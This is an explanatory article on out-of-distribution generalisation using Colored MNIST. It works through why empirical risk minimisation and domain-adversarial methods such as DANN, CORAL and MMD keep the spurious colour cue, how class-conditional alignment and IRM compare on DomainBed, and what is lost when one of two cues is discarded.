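# Domain-agnostic representations and out-of-distribution generalisation: why discarding shape or colour is not enough in Colored MNIST

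## Colored MNIST and the problem of unreliable cues

Out-of-distribution generalisation is accurate prediction on data whose distribution differs from that of the training data. Most machine learning theory deals with an easier case, in which training and test examples come from the same source. Arjovsky (2019), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, illustrates the difference with a translation program trained on United Nations documents. Translating more of these documents is an in-distribution problem, while translating users' colloquial requests, which have different words and shorter sentences, is an out-of-distribution problem. The same difficulty arises when a self-driving car is used in a new city or a diagnostic program in a new hospital.

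Methods for this problem usually start from training data drawn from several sources, with the source of each example recorded. Each source is a *domain* (many papers say "environment") with its own joint distribution of inputs and labels. Researchers test the model on a *target domain* and use none of its labels in training. Something must stay the same between the training domains and the target, or the training data would be useless there. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) points out that the methods differ mainly in what they assume stays the same.

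### Cows on grass and cows on sand

The stock example is a cow on a beach. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran photographs of cows through a commercial image tagger. It labelled cows on an alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For two pictures of cows by the sea, its five most confident labels included "water" and "beach" but not "cow", though one picture also got "mammal".

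*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) turned this into a thought experiment with two domains. The task is to tell cows from camels. In one domain, 80% of the cows stand on green pasture; in the other, 90% do. Most camels stand in deserts. Each picture has two *cues*, or properties that carry information about the label. The animal's shape is a *stable cue* because its relation to the label is the same in every domain. The colour of the ground is an *unstable cue* because its relation to the label changes between domains; the literature mostly calls such cues "spurious". A classifier that labels green pictures "cow" and beige ones "camel" does well in both training domains but fails in a target domain where the cows stand on beaches.

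Beery and colleagues also measured the effect on camera traps, fixed cameras triggered by an animal's heat or movement. Their classifier mislabelled 19% of pictures from its training locations and 41% from new locations in the same region. Cropping the pictures to the animal reduced these error rates to 8% and 20%, but the rate still more than doubled at new locations. The problem has persisted since 2018. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026), which accompanies a detector for British mammals, warns that camera-trap models still "tend to learn the cameras as much as the animals".

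### What ordinary training optimises

An image classifier has two parts. The first, φ, computes a set of internal features from an image x, called the *representation*. The second, w, maps those features to a label, so the whole predictor is f(x) = w(φ(x)). The usual way to train it is *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), which pools the examples from all the training domains and adjusts both parts to minimise the average error.

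ERM has a strong justification when test examples come from the same distribution as the training examples. With enough data, and without further assumptions, no method does better. The justification lapses when the target differs. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore judge a predictor by its worst domain,

R^OOD(f) = max R^e(f), taken over every domain e that could plausibly occur,

where R^e(f) is the expected error of f in domain e. The training data cover only a few of those domains, so nobody can minimise this quantity directly.

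Pooling also discards the only evidence that could separate stable cues from unstable ones, the record of where each example came from. This happened with MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits. The original digits came from different writers under different conditions, and MNIST's makers shuffled them so that the training and test sets would have similar mixes of writers. Arjovsky and colleagues remark that after the shuffle, nobody can tell which features of a digit are stable across writers.

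### How to build Colored MNIST

Photographs contain too many cues to count, and nobody knows exactly how reliable each one is. Arjovsky and colleagues wanted a dataset in which they could set each cue's reliability, so they built one from MNIST in four steps.

1. Give each image a preliminary label: 0 if the digit is 0 to 4, and 1 if it is 5 to 9.
2. Flip that label with probability 0.25. The result is the final label, which the model has to predict.
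3. Draw a colour code by copying the final label and then flipping the copy with probability p, the *flip rate*. The flip rate is 0.2 in one training domain, 0.1 in the other and 0.9 in the target domain.
4. Colour the digit red if the code is 1 and green if it is 0.

*An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Choe, Ham and Park, 2020) describes the usual version of Colored MNIST, in which the two training domains split 50,000 images between them and the target domain has 10,000.

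A handwritten 7, for example, has a preliminary label of 1. The second step leaves this label unchanged with probability 0.75. If the final label is 1, the digit is red with probability 0.8 in the training domain with flip rate 0.2, and with probability 0.9 in the one with flip rate 0.1. In the target domain, such a digit is green with probability 0.9.

The second step changes the label of the 7 to 0 with a probability of one in four. The colour is based on this final label, so in the training domains the 7 is then probably green. For a green 7 with the label 0, colour predicts the label correctly and shape does not. Colour therefore carries information about the random label flip, which is independent of shape.

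Shape agrees with the final label 75% of the time in every domain, because the label flip has the same probability everywhere. Colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training domain, 90% in the other and 10% in the target.

### Why ERM follows colour

If the two training domains are equally large, colour agrees with the label in 85% of the pooled images. The colour flip is independent of the label flip, so multiplying their probabilities gives the share of images in each of four cases.

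| Case | Pooled training data | Target domain |
|---|---|---|
| Both cues right | 63.75% | 7.5% |
| Only shape right | 11.25% | 67.5% |
| Only colour right | 21.25% | 2.5% |
| Both cues wrong | 3.75% | 22.5% |

The model's choice of cue matters only in the two middle rows, where shape and colour conflict. In these rows, colour is right more often in the training data, by 21.25 to 11.25, or 17 to 9, but shape is right more often in the target domain, by 27 to 1.

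The same odds hold for the green 7. Of 10,000 sevens in the pooled training data, 7,500 keep the label 1, and 15% of those (1,125) are green. The other 2,500 have the label 0, and 85% of those (2,125) are green. A green 7 therefore has the label 0 about 65% of the time, and a model that minimises its average error has to predict 0 for it. In the target domain, 6,750 green sevens have the label 1 and 250 have the label 0, so the best prediction for an identical image is 1.

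Colored MNIST is unusual because the domain changes which label a given image should have. In the other six multi-domain datasets that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared, the domain changes what the images look like but probably not how they should be labelled.

Reweighting the training domains does not help. Colour predicts the label more accurately than shape in both domains (80% against 75% in one, 90% against 75% in the other), so a method that minimises the error in the worst training domain also relies on colour. The only sign in the training data that colour is unreliable is that its accuracy differs between the two domains. Choe and colleagues note that if the colour flip rate were the same in both, no algorithm could tell the stable cue from the unstable one.

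The argument depends on the label flip in the second step. Arjovsky observes in his thesis that in the cow example, the animal's shape always predicts the label correctly, while the green background does so only about 90% of the time. ERM with unlimited data would therefore use shape. In practice, it fails on cow images because data are finite and large networks tend to learn the easier pattern. In Colored MNIST, the label noise makes shape less predictive of the label than colour, so more data of the same kind would only strengthen the network's reliance on colour.

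### The results

Arjovsky and colleagues trained small neural networks on the two training domains and averaged the results over ten runs. With ERM, the networks reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% on the target domain. Random guessing would have scored 50%.

A rule that used only colour would score 85% in training and 10% on the target domain. The extra two points in training probably come from memorised images, and the extra seven on the target mean that shape still decided some of the answers. Later experiments also did far worse than guessing on the target domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz got 10.0%, the same as the pure colour rule, and got 10.0% again with a method that gives more weight to the domain with the larger error. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports 27.2% for ERM with only 5,000 images per training domain, though with a large spread between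 runs.

If the arithmetic above is right, ERM should switch from shape to colour when colour agrees with the label in more than about 75% of training images, because colour is then the more reliable cue. Pal, Varshney and Rai (2025), in *Shortcut Invariance*, kept the 25% label noise and varied how often colour agreed with the label in training. At 50% agreement, where colour carries no information, ERM scored 73.8% on the target. It scored 66.7% at 70% agreement, 27.3% at 90% and zero at 100%.

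The experiments of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz provide a second check, because they used each of the three domains in turn as the target. When the domain with reversed colours was among the training domains, colour agreed with the label in about half of the pooled data, and ERM scored 72.7% and 73.2% on the held-out domain. ERM's average over the three turns, 52.0%, is close to chance, but it combines these two good results with a score of about 10% when the reversed-colour domain was the target.

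Arjovsky and colleagues also trained a network on greyscale copies of the images. It scored 73.5% in training and 73.0% on the target domain. Reversing the colours made no difference because the network's images had no colour. The network could not have done much better, because the second step flips a quarter of the labels at random and a digit's shape does not show whether its label was flipped. A model that reads every digit perfectly and uses shape alone is therefore right 75% of the time. The missing two points are presumably digits that the network misread.

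### Whether removing the unstable cue is enough

The greyscale result suggests that we could find whatever varies between domains, remove it from the representation, and predict from the rest. In Colored MNIST, this is easy for someone who already knows that colour is the unreliable cue. It is harder with photographs, because the background is not a separate channel that an engineer could delete. For example, *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) shows that CLIP, a widely used family of models that learn from pictures paired with text, can identify a water ouzel by the water around it.

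So researchers have looked for training methods that find the unstable cues automatically, using a record of which domain each image came from. One popular approach, domain-adversarial training, aims to learn a *domain-agnostic representation*, which has the same distribution in every domain and so does not reveal an image's domain. Invariant risk minimisation, for which Arjovsky and colleagues built Colored MNIST, instead seeks a representation on which a single final classifier is best in every training domain.

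A representation that hides the domain may still contain the unstable cue, and a model without that cue may still give wrong answers in a new domain. Discarding colour also removes useful information. Colour predicts the wrong label for about 90% of the images in the target domain, so a model adjusted for this reversal could use colour to classify about 90% of them correctly, compared with 75% using shape. Discarding colour is still a good precaution when the model cannot learn how colour relates to the label in the new domain.

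Discarding colour can be more harmful when colour is not merely spurious. *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (2026) uses a variant of Colored MNIST with two regimes, and colour is merely spurious in only one of them. Some test domains reverse the sign of colour's effect on the label. In the extreme case, the label depends on shape and colour jointly, and neither cue alone predicts it better than chance. A model that has discarded colour then can't use shape to predict the label either.

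## Training a network to hide the domain, and why colour survives

Domain-adversarial training uses a second classifier to make the representation domain-agnostic. This classifier predicts the domain from the representation, and training adjusts the representation until those predictions are no better than chance. Yaroslav Ganin and Victor Lempitsky introduced the method in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014), and Ganin developed it with a larger group in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015). A network trained this way is called a domain-adversarial neural network, or DANN.

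Ganin's group worked on domain adaptation, where unlabelled images from the target domain are available during training. In out-of-distribution generalisation, no target images are available, so researchers apply the same procedure to the training domains alone. They assume that if a representation hides which training domain an image came from, it will also hide whether an image came from a new domain.

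### How the reversed gradient works

A DANN keeps the two parts of an ordinary image classifier, here called the encoder φ and the label classifier w. It adds a domain classifier d, which predicts the domain from the representation. One step of training goes like this:

1. Draw a batch of images from each training domain and compute their representations.
2. Compute the label loss, which measures how wrong w is about the labels, and the domain loss, which measures how wrong d is about the domains.
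3. Adjust w to lower the label loss, and adjust d to lower the domain loss.
4. Adjust φ to lower the label loss and *raise* the domain loss.

Repeating these steps is a search for the solution of

min over φ and w, max over d, of L_label(φ, w) − λ · L_domain(φ, d),

where the number λ sets how much hiding the domain counts against predicting the label. Because of the minus sign, the maximum over d is the domain classifier with the smallest loss. The encoder therefore has to defeat the best available domain classifier, not a weak one. The solution is a saddle point, at which no small change to d raises the whole expression and no small change to φ or w lowers it.

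The fourth step looks awkward to program because standard software only lowers losses, by computing a gradient (the direction in which the loss grows fastest) and moving the other way. Ganin and Lempitsky solved this by placing a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the domain classifier. The layer leaves the representation unchanged on the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −λ on the backward pass. The domain classifier therefore learns normally, while the reversed gradient pushes the encoder to raise the domain loss. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* points out that without the reversal, training would make the domains look less alike, because that also lowers the domain loss.

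If even a perfect domain classifier can only guess, the representation has the same distribution in both training domains:

P(φ(X) | domain 1) = P(φ(X) | domain 2).

The label does not appear in this equation. It affects the representation only through the label loss.

### Matching without a domain classifier

Training one network against another can be unstable, so some methods instead measure the difference between domains with a formula and add the result to the label loss as a penalty.

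CORAL (short for correlation alignment) compares the mean and the covariance of the features:

E[φ(X) | domain 1] = E[φ(X) | domain 2] and Cov[φ(X) | domain 1] = Cov[φ(X) | domain 2].

The covariance measures how much each feature varies and how strongly each pair of features varies together. Matching the mean and covariance is a weaker condition than DANN's, because two distributions can share both and still differ.

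Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) takes a large family of functions of the representation and finds the one whose average differs most between the two domains. The size of that difference is the penalty. If the family is rich enough, the penalty is zero only when the two domains' distributions are identical, so MMD enforces the same equality as a perfect DANN.

### What a domain classifier can learn from Colored MNIST

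Suppose that the labels 0 and 1 are equally common. In a domain with flip rate p, the share of red digits is then

½ · (1 − p) + ½ · p = ½,

whatever p is. Half the digits are red in both training domains, and half are red in the target domain too. A representation that contains only colour therefore hides the domain perfectly. So does a representation that contains only shape, because the same digits occur in the same proportions everywhere.

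What differs is how often the two cues agree. Shape and colour agree when a digit from 5 to 9 is red or a digit from 0 to 4 is green. This happens when both cues match the label or when neither does:

P(agree) = 0.75 · (1 − p) + 0.25 · p = 0.75 − 0.5p.

The agreement rate is 65% in the training domain with flip rate 0.2, 70% in the one with flip rate 0.1, and 30% in the target domain.

A perfect domain classifier that sees both cues can tell the domains apart only by how often the cues agree, which is in 70% of images from the domain with flip rate 0.1 and 65% from the other. Its best strategy is to guess the first domain when the cues agree and the second when they conflict. That guess is right for 70% of images from the first domain and 35% from the second, or 52.5% on average. *Representation via Representations* (Deng, Ding and colleagues, 2020) gives the general rule that, for two domains,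 the best classifier's two hit rates add up to 1 plus the total variation distance. That distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. Here the event is agreement and the gap is 0.05, so the hit rates add up to 1.05.

Even from the raw images, no network can identify the domain of new images with more than 52.5% accuracy, so the encoder is almost domain-agnostic before adversarial training. The small difference between domains is also easily hidden by sampling variation. *Exploiting Domain-Specific Features to Enhance Domain Generalization* (Bui, Tran and colleagues, 2021) uses batches of 64 images per domain for its MNIST experiments. In such a batch, the cues agree for about 42 images from one domain and 45 from the other, and random sampling typically shifts each count by about four.

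The same applies to CORAL, although it measures the difference between domains in another way. If the two colours are coded as +1 and −1, and the two groups of digits likewise, each cue has mean 0 and variance 1 in every domain. Only the covariance between the cues changes, from 0.30 and 0.40 in the training domains to −0.40 in the target. Discarding either cue removes this covariance from the representation and therefore removes the penalty.

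### Why the label loss favours colour

The network can thus hide the domain completely by discarding either colour or shape. The domain loss is the same either way, so the label loss determines which one the network discards. Colour predicts 85% of the training labels and shape predicts 75%, so the network keeps colour.

Discarding shape does not reduce the best possible training accuracy, because the best rule that uses both cues follows colour whenever they conflict and so also scores 85%. Shape does provide information about how confident to be. This matters in training because networks usually minimise the cross-entropy, the average of −log(probability given to the correct answer), which is lower when confidence is well judged. The table gives the lowest cross-entropy that a network could reach on the pooled training domains, along with the accuracy of the best training rule on the target.

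| Representation contains | Training accuracy | Target accuracy | Label loss | Domain loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 75% | 75% | 0.562 | 0.6931 |
| Colour only | 85% | 10% | 0.423 | 0.6931 |
| Both | 85% | 10% | 0.354 | 0.6917 |

A domain loss of 0.6931 (the natural logarithm of 2) means the domain classifier is guessing. Compared with colour alone, keeping both cues lowers the label loss by 0.068 and the domain loss by only 0.0014. With λ = 1, the default for DANN in Bui and colleagues' settings, the network should therefore keep both cues and mostly follow colour. Dropping shape to hide the domain becomes the better choice at a λ of about 48. Dropping colour is not the best choice at any λ, because colour alone hides the domain as well as shape alone does and has a lower label loss.

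So the wrong representation optimises the objective, and neither a stronger domain classifier nor longer training would change that. A colour-only representation would be domain-agnostic across the training and target domains, but would still give the wrong answer for 90% of target images.

Adversarial training does better on variants of the dataset in which the label loss favours shape. In one of Deng and colleagues' experiments, red went with the label 0 in 80% of images in one training domain and with the label 1 in 80% of images in the other. Shape still agreed with the label 75% of the time. On target images with random colours, their adversarial method scored 69.7%, close to the ceiling for shape, and IRM scored 69.0%. Reversing the colours between training domains makes the domain easier to recognise, since the best possible domain classifier would now be right 65% of the time. But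 it also makes colour useless for predicting the label in the pooled data, where the two match only half the time. ERM would probably have learned shape here too. Deng and colleagues compared their method on Colored MNIST only with other invariance methods, so the result does not show that the domain classifier was responsible for the accuracy.

They also tried versions without label noise, in which shape determines the label completely. Their method scored 97.7% on white digits after training on six domains of differently coloured digits, but 86.1% with only three of those domains. In these versions, though, the label loss and the domain loss both favour shape, which the original Colored MNIST was built to prevent.

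### Aligning the domains within each class

Matching whole distributions causes a different problem when a class is more common in one domain than in another. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of two domains in which the label 1 makes up 50% and 90% of the images. If the representation has the same distribution in both, so do the predictions made from it. A classifier that predicts 1 for half the images in the first domain must also do so in the second, where its accuracy can be at most 60%, because it can correctly label at most 50% of the images as 1 and 10% as 0.

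Class-conditional alignment avoids this by comparing only images that have the same label. Its adversarial version, known as CDANN or C-DANN, enforces one equality for every label y:

P(φ(X) | Y = y, domain 1) = P(φ(X) | Y = y, domain 2).

In Colored MNIST, this condition rules out colour but not shape. Among digits with the label 1, 80% are red in one training domain and 90% in the other, so a representation that contains colour violates the condition. Shape satisfies it, because 75% of the digits with the label 1 are high digits (5 to 9) in every domain. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore accept that class-conditional methods could in principle solve Colored MNIST as well as IRM does.

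In practice the incentive to discard colour is weak. Given an image's label and colour, a domain classifier can identify the domain 55% of the time, only slightly better than 52.5%, and its loss is about 0.010 below that of guessing. Discarding colour removes this advantage but raises the network's label loss from 0.354 to 0.562, so it is worthwhile only when λ exceeds about 21. CDANN's objective can therefore favour the right representation, as DANN's cannot, but only with a much heavier penalty than the usual default. In Deng and colleagues' experiment with reversed colours, a class-conditional adversarial method scored 71.1%, slightly above their own method's 69.7%.

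Arjovsky and colleagues warn that class-conditional alignment also fails if the mix of digits changes between domains, which Colored MNIST holds fixed. Suppose that high digits make up 50% of the images in the domain with flip rate 0.2 but 60% in the domain with flip rate 0.1. A high digit still has the label 1 three times out of four in both domains, so shape is equally reliable in each. But the share of high digits rises from 75% to 82% among images with the label 1, and from 25% to 33% among images with the label 0. The method penalises shape for these gaps, which are nearly as large as the ten-point gap for colour.

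DANN would do even worse on this data. The overall share of high digits differs by ten percentage points between the two domains, while the share of red digits differs by only four. A domain classifier would therefore learn more from shape, the stable cue, than from colour, and the reversed gradient would push the encoder to drop shape.

Arjovsky and colleagues prove a general version of this point. In their setting, a fixed rule assigns each input a label, which is sometimes flipped at random, and the domains differ only in how common each input is. A single prediction rule based on the raw input can therefore work equally well in every domain. But except in cases with probability zero, a representation can satisfy the class-conditional equality only by discarding all information about the input.

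### Which equality suits which data

Whether to match domains overall, within each class or not at all depends on the causal relationships in the data. Suppose a tumour causes a shadow on an X-ray, and 80% of patients with the tumour have the shadow, compared with 10% of other patients. Two hospitals differ only in how common the tumour is, with 50% of patients having it in the first and 10% in the second. Class-conditional alignment keeps the shadow as a cue, because the shadow is equally common among tumour patients in both hospitals. DANN penalises it, because 45% of all patients have a shadow in the first hospital and only 17% in the second. A patient with a shadow has an 89% chance of having the tumour in the first hospital and a 47% chance in the second, so no single prediction rule is exactly right in both.

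When people label pictures by looking at them, the content of the picture causes the label, rather than the reverse. If the labellers follow the same rule everywhere, the probability of a label given the picture stays fixed, while the pictures may change from domain to domain. A method that matches distributions, overall or within classes, can then discard useful cues unnecessarily. IRM instead requires that a single final classifier be best in every domain, and this condition does hold.

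In MNIST, one can say that the digit a writer had in mind caused the strokes, or that the strokes caused an annotator to write down a label. Arjovsky and colleagues discuss both readings in a dialogue at the end of their paper. Colored MNIST is less ambiguous because its makers specified in code that shape is a cause of the label and colour is an effect of it. The mix of shapes and the share of each label are the same in every domain, so shape passes all three tests: overall matching, class-conditional matching and the single classifier. Colour passes only overall matching, which is the test that DANN and MMD apply.

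Colored MNIST suits CDANN because the mix of digits is the same in both training domains, and a change in that mix would have broken the equality for shape. The shares of red and green are also the same in both domains, so colour alone does not reveal the domain, which puts DANN at a disadvantage. If 70% of the digits were red in one training domain and 50% in the other, a domain classifier could use colour by itself, and training with DANN would put some pressure on the network to remove it.

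### The DomainBed scores

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran their experiments on DomainBed, a software testbed they built to train methods under identical conditions. For each method and target, the software draws 20 random combinations of settings and trains a network with each. It holds back 20% of each domain's images to choose among these networks. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated the whole study three times with fresh random choices, which meant training 45,900 networks. For Colored MNIST, they divided the 70,000 digits evenly among the three domains.

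Bui and colleagues report the following accuracies (in per cent) on DomainBed's version of Colored MNIST, with settings chosen using images from the training domains. ARM (adaptive risk minimisation) uses an extra network to compute a description of the domain, which the classifier receives along with the image.

| Method | Target: flip rate 0.1 | Target: flip rate 0.2 | Target: flip rate 0.9 | Average |
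|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 71.7 | 72.9 | 10.0 | 51.5 |
| DANN | 71.4 | 73.1 | 10.0 | 51.5 |
| CDANN | 72.0 | 73.0 | 10.2 | 51.7 |
| CORAL | 71.6 | 73.1 | 9.9 | 51.5 |
| MMD | 71.4 | 73.1 | 9.9 | 51.5 |
| IRM | 72.5 | 73.3 | 10.2 | 52.0 |
| ARM | 82.0 | 76.5 | 10.2 | 56.2 |

Each average again combines two good results with a very bad one. Like ERM, the other methods learn shape when the reversed domain is part of the training data and rely on colour when it is the target. A network that used shape perfectly in the first case and colour perfectly in the second would average 53.3%, and the first six methods are all slightly below that. The half-point difference between ERM and IRM comes mostly from the target with flip rate 0.1, and little of it comes from resisting colour.

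ARM is an exception on two of the targets. Shape alone can't predict more than 75% of the labels, so a score of 82.0% means that ARM also used colour, and used it correctly. Presumably its description of the domain contains some information about how colour relates to the label there. This did not help on the reversed domain, where ARM scored 10.2%, because red was associated with the label 1 in both of its training domains.

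Later methods show the same pattern. *HMOE* (2022) reports results for Mixup, which trains on blends of images from different domains, and Fish, which matches the domains' gradients. Mixup averaged 51.9%, with 10.4% on the reversed domain, and Fish averaged 51.5%, with 10.2%. CORAL again averaged 51.4%, with 9.9% on the reversed domain.

### How the choice of settings changes the ranking

Some of the 20 networks may have learned shape, even though the reported score is 10%. The software picks the network with the best accuracy on held-out images from the training domains, where a network that relies on colour scores about 85% and one that relies on shape scores at most 75%. So if adversarial training had removed colour in one of the runs, the software would have discarded that network.

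Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete until its inventors say how to choose its settings, and they compared three ways of choosing. One alternative to the usual way is to hold out each training domain in turn, pick the settings that do best on the held-out domains, and then retrain on all of them. This is a strange test for DANN or CORAL when there are only two training domains, because holding one out leaves the other with nothing to match. If one of the two is the reversed domain, a colour-based network trained on the other domain scores far below 50% on it. A network that has learned nothing scores 50%, so its settings are the ones chosen. The results suggest that this often happened. CDANN scored 50.5% and 49.4% on the two ordinary targets, more than 20 points below its scores with the usual selection, and ERM scored about 46% on both. On the reversed target, ERM and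 DANN stayed at about 10%.

Settings can also be chosen using labelled images from the target domain itself. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this an oracle and don't regard it as a valid benchmark. They limited each method to 20 evaluations on those images, one for each combination of settings, and did not allow early stopping. The oracle still helps show what the methods can learn. These are the methods' scores on the reversed domain, again in per cent.

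| Method | Settings chosen on training domains | Settings chosen on the target |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 10.0 | 30.0 |
| DANN | 10.0 | 29.3 |
| CORAL | 10.1 | 29.4 |
| CDANN | 10.4 | 40.5 |
| MMD | 10.5 | 50.2 |
| IRM | 10.1 | 65.2 |

Even with this help, DANN and CORAL do no better than ERM, as expected if their objectives do not favour shape over colour. CDANN scores ten points higher than ERM, which fits the calculation that class-conditional alignment can discourage the use of colour when the penalty is large enough. But CDANN is still below chance, and its score varied more between repetitions than those of the other methods.

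MMD scored 50.2%, which is what a network gets by giving every image the same label, and its three repetitions hardly differed. Its 21-point lead over DANN, which enforces the same equality, therefore doesn't show that it succeeded. The most likely explanation is that a very strong penalty removed all the information from the representation, including information about the domain.

Oracle selection moves IRM from the middle of a group of nearly equal scores to 15 points ahead of MMD, making it the only one of the six methods to beat guessing on this target. Arjovsky and colleagues had reported 66.9% for IRM on their own reversed domain, so its published results on Colored MNIST range from 10% to 67%. *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* (2024) cautions, however, that DomainBed's settings for Colored MNIST are completely different from the original ones. Oracle selection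 also requires labelled target images, so nobody could use it on a truly new domain, and anyone who had those images could simply train on them.

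## What is lost when one of two cues is discarded

When a network discards one of two cues to hide the domain, what it loses depends on how the cues are related. If both carry the same information about the label, it loses nothing. If each provides separate evidence, its predictions become less certain and sometimes less accurate. If the label depends only on the combination of the two, neither cue helps predict it without the other.

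Accuracy does not register all of these losses, so it helps to measure information as well. The uncertainty, or entropy, of a label that is 1 with probability q is

H(q) = −q · log₂ q − (1 − q) · log₂(1 − q).

The entropy H of a two-valued label measures uncertainty about it, and is 1 bit when both values are equally likely and 0 when the label is certain. The mutual information between a cue and the label is the average drop in this uncertainty from learning the cue. If the labels are equally common and a two-valued cue agrees with each of them with probability a, the mutual information is 1 − H(a), where H(a) is the entropy when one value has probability a. Shape in Colored MNIST agrees with the label with probability 0.75, so it carries 0.19 bits. A cue that is always wrong carries 1 bit, as much as one that is always right, because inverting it gives the label.

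### Cues that repeat each other

If each digit in Colored MNIST were coloured by its shape instead of its label, every high digit (5 to 9) would be red and every low digit green. Shape and colour would then predict the same 75% of the labels, and a model using both would do no better. Shape alone, colour alone and the two together would each carry 0.19 bits of information about the label, so discarding colour would lose no information.

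Discarding one cue can also bring a large benefit. If the colours in the target domain are random, a model that kept only shape still scores 75% there, while one that kept only colour falls to 50%. But both cues predict the training labels equally well and neither reveals the domain, so neither the label loss nor the domain loss of a domain-adversarial network favours shape over colour.

Two cues can be equally informative without carrying the same information. In *Quantifying synergistic mutual information*, Griffith and Koch (2012) give an example in which the label has four equally likely values, which can be written as two binary digits. One cue gives the first digit and the other the second. Each cue carries 1 bit and together they carry 2, so discarding either one loses a bit that the other cannot replace.

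### Complementary cues in Colored MNIST

In the real Colored MNIST, colour depends on the label and not directly on the shape. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) calls two cues complementary if they are independent given the label and the domain. Colored MNIST meets this condition because the colour flip is a separate random draw. *Conditional entropy minimization principle for learning domain invariant representation features* (2022) bases its theory on the same observation about a coloured, two-class version of MNIST.

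The label and colour flips are independent, so their probabilities can be multiplied. In the training domain with flip rate 0.2, a high red digit with the label 1 has probability 0.5 · 0.75 · 0.8 = 0.30, and one with the label 0 has probability 0.5 · 0.25 · 0.2 = 0.025. A high red digit therefore has the label 1 with probability 0.30 / 0.325, or 92.3%. The same calculation applies to the other combinations of shape and colour.

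| Digit and colour | Share of images | Probability that the label is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| High, red | 32.5% | 92.3% |
| High, green | 17.5% | 42.9% |
| Low, red | 17.5% | 57.1% |
| Low, green | 32.5% | 7.7% |

The best rule follows colour in every row, as it does in the pooled data, so adding shape changes no predictions and accuracy stays at the 80% that colour achieves alone.

Information about the label does rise, from 0.19 bits with shape alone and 0.28 bits with colour alone to 0.40 bits with both. The improvement is in the model's confidence. With colour alone, a model has to assign every image the same 80% confidence. With both cues, it can assign 92.3% to the 65% of images on which the cues agree and only 57.1% to the rest. This would matter to a user who can refer doubtful cases to a person, because a model that answers only when the cues agree is wrong on 8% of the images it answers,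 instead of 20%.

Measured separately, the two cues carry a total of 0.47 bits, more than the 0.40 bits they carry together. For complementary cues, the difference equals the mutual information between the cues. Shape and colour agree 65% of the time in this domain, so they share 1 − H(0.65) = 0.07 bits.

*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* also proves how to combine such cues. If the log-odds of a label is the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of the alternative, then

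log-odds(both cues) = log-odds(shape) + log-odds(colour) − log-odds(no cues).

The last term is zero because the labels are equally common. Shape gives odds of 3 to 1 and colour gives 4 to 1. When they agree, the odds multiply to 12 to 1. When they conflict, the odds are 4 to 3 in favour of the label colour indicates. With only two cues of fixed strength, the best prediction always follows the stronger cue, so using both is no more accurate than using the stronger one alone.

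### When the lost information costs accuracy

Discarding colour reduces accuracy only when colour, used correctly, predicts the label better than shape does, which happens when the flip rate is below 0.25 or above 0.75. At a flip rate of 0.2, accuracy falls by 5 percentage points. At 0.3, accuracy does not fall, but the model still loses 0.09 bits of information about the label.

Discarding colour lowers the achievable accuracy in the target domain by 15 points, from the 90% that inverted colour allows to the 75% that shape allows. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* reports a similar gap on that domain, with 72.1% for a network trained on greyscale images and 89.9% for one trained on coloured images with target labels. Its own method recovers most of the difference without those labels. The comparison assumes that the model can learn how colour relates to the label in the new domain.

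Treating cues as two-valued and fixed in strength also understates how much a second cue can help. Suppose the flip rate is 0.3, so that shape outweighs colour on any clearly written digit. If a scrawled digit is equally likely to be a 4 or a 9, a model that uses colour can still classify it correctly 70% of the time, while a model without colour is right only half the time.

More cues help too. As a constructed example, take three complementary cues, each right 75% of the time. A majority vote is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

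0.75³ + 3 · 0.75² · 0.25 = 0.844.

Discarding any one of the three cues brings accuracy back to 75%. The third cue adds 9 points even though the second adds none, so a researcher who compared only one cue with two might wrongly conclude that extra cues are worthless. With five such cues, the majority is right 90% of the time. Photographs usually contain many weak cues, so a method that removes several of them for being slightly unstable could lose a good deal of accuracy.

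### When the label is the exclusive-or of the cues

The next dataset is also a constructed example. High digits have the code 1 and low digits 0, and red has the code 1 and green 0. The label is the exclusive-or of the two codes, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. High green digits and low red digits therefore have the label 1, and high red digits and low green digits have the label 0. There is no label noise.

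If all four combinations of digit group and colour are equally common, half of the high digits have the label 1, and so do half of the red ones. Either cue alone therefore gives 50% accuracy and 0 bits of information about the label, while both together give 100% accuracy and 1 bit.

When the label is the exclusive-or of the colour and whether the digit is high or low, the two cues are not complementary. They are independent overall, but among images with the same label, the colour determines whether the digit is high or low. In Colored MNIST, the cues are instead correlated overall and independent given the label. Under exclusive-or, each cue contributes log-odds of zero, so the rule that worked for Colored MNIST predicts 50% for every image. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* uses exclusive-or as its example of a task on which fitting the cues separately fails.

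Now suppose the data come from two domains, with 90% of the digits red in one and 90% green in the other. High and low digits are equally common in both domains, and the same exclusive-or rule applies. Colour now predicts the domain, since guessing the domain from a digit's colour is right 90% of the time. A method that discards the cue that predicts the domain would therefore discard colour.

Shape alone carries no information about the domain, but its relation to the label now depends on the domain. In the red domain, most low digits are red and have the label 1, so the rule "low means 1" is right 90% of the time. In the green domain, most low digits are green and have the label 0, so the same rule is right 10% of the time. The opposite rule is right 10% of the time in the red domain and 90% in the green domain. On the pooled data, each rule is right half the time.

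Without colour, shape is therefore an unstable cue here, although it is the stable one in Colored MNIST. Colour alone has the same relation to the label in both domains, but only because it doesn't predict the label in either. Someone who tested the cues separately would reject shape as unstable and colour as useless, although together they determine the label in every domain.

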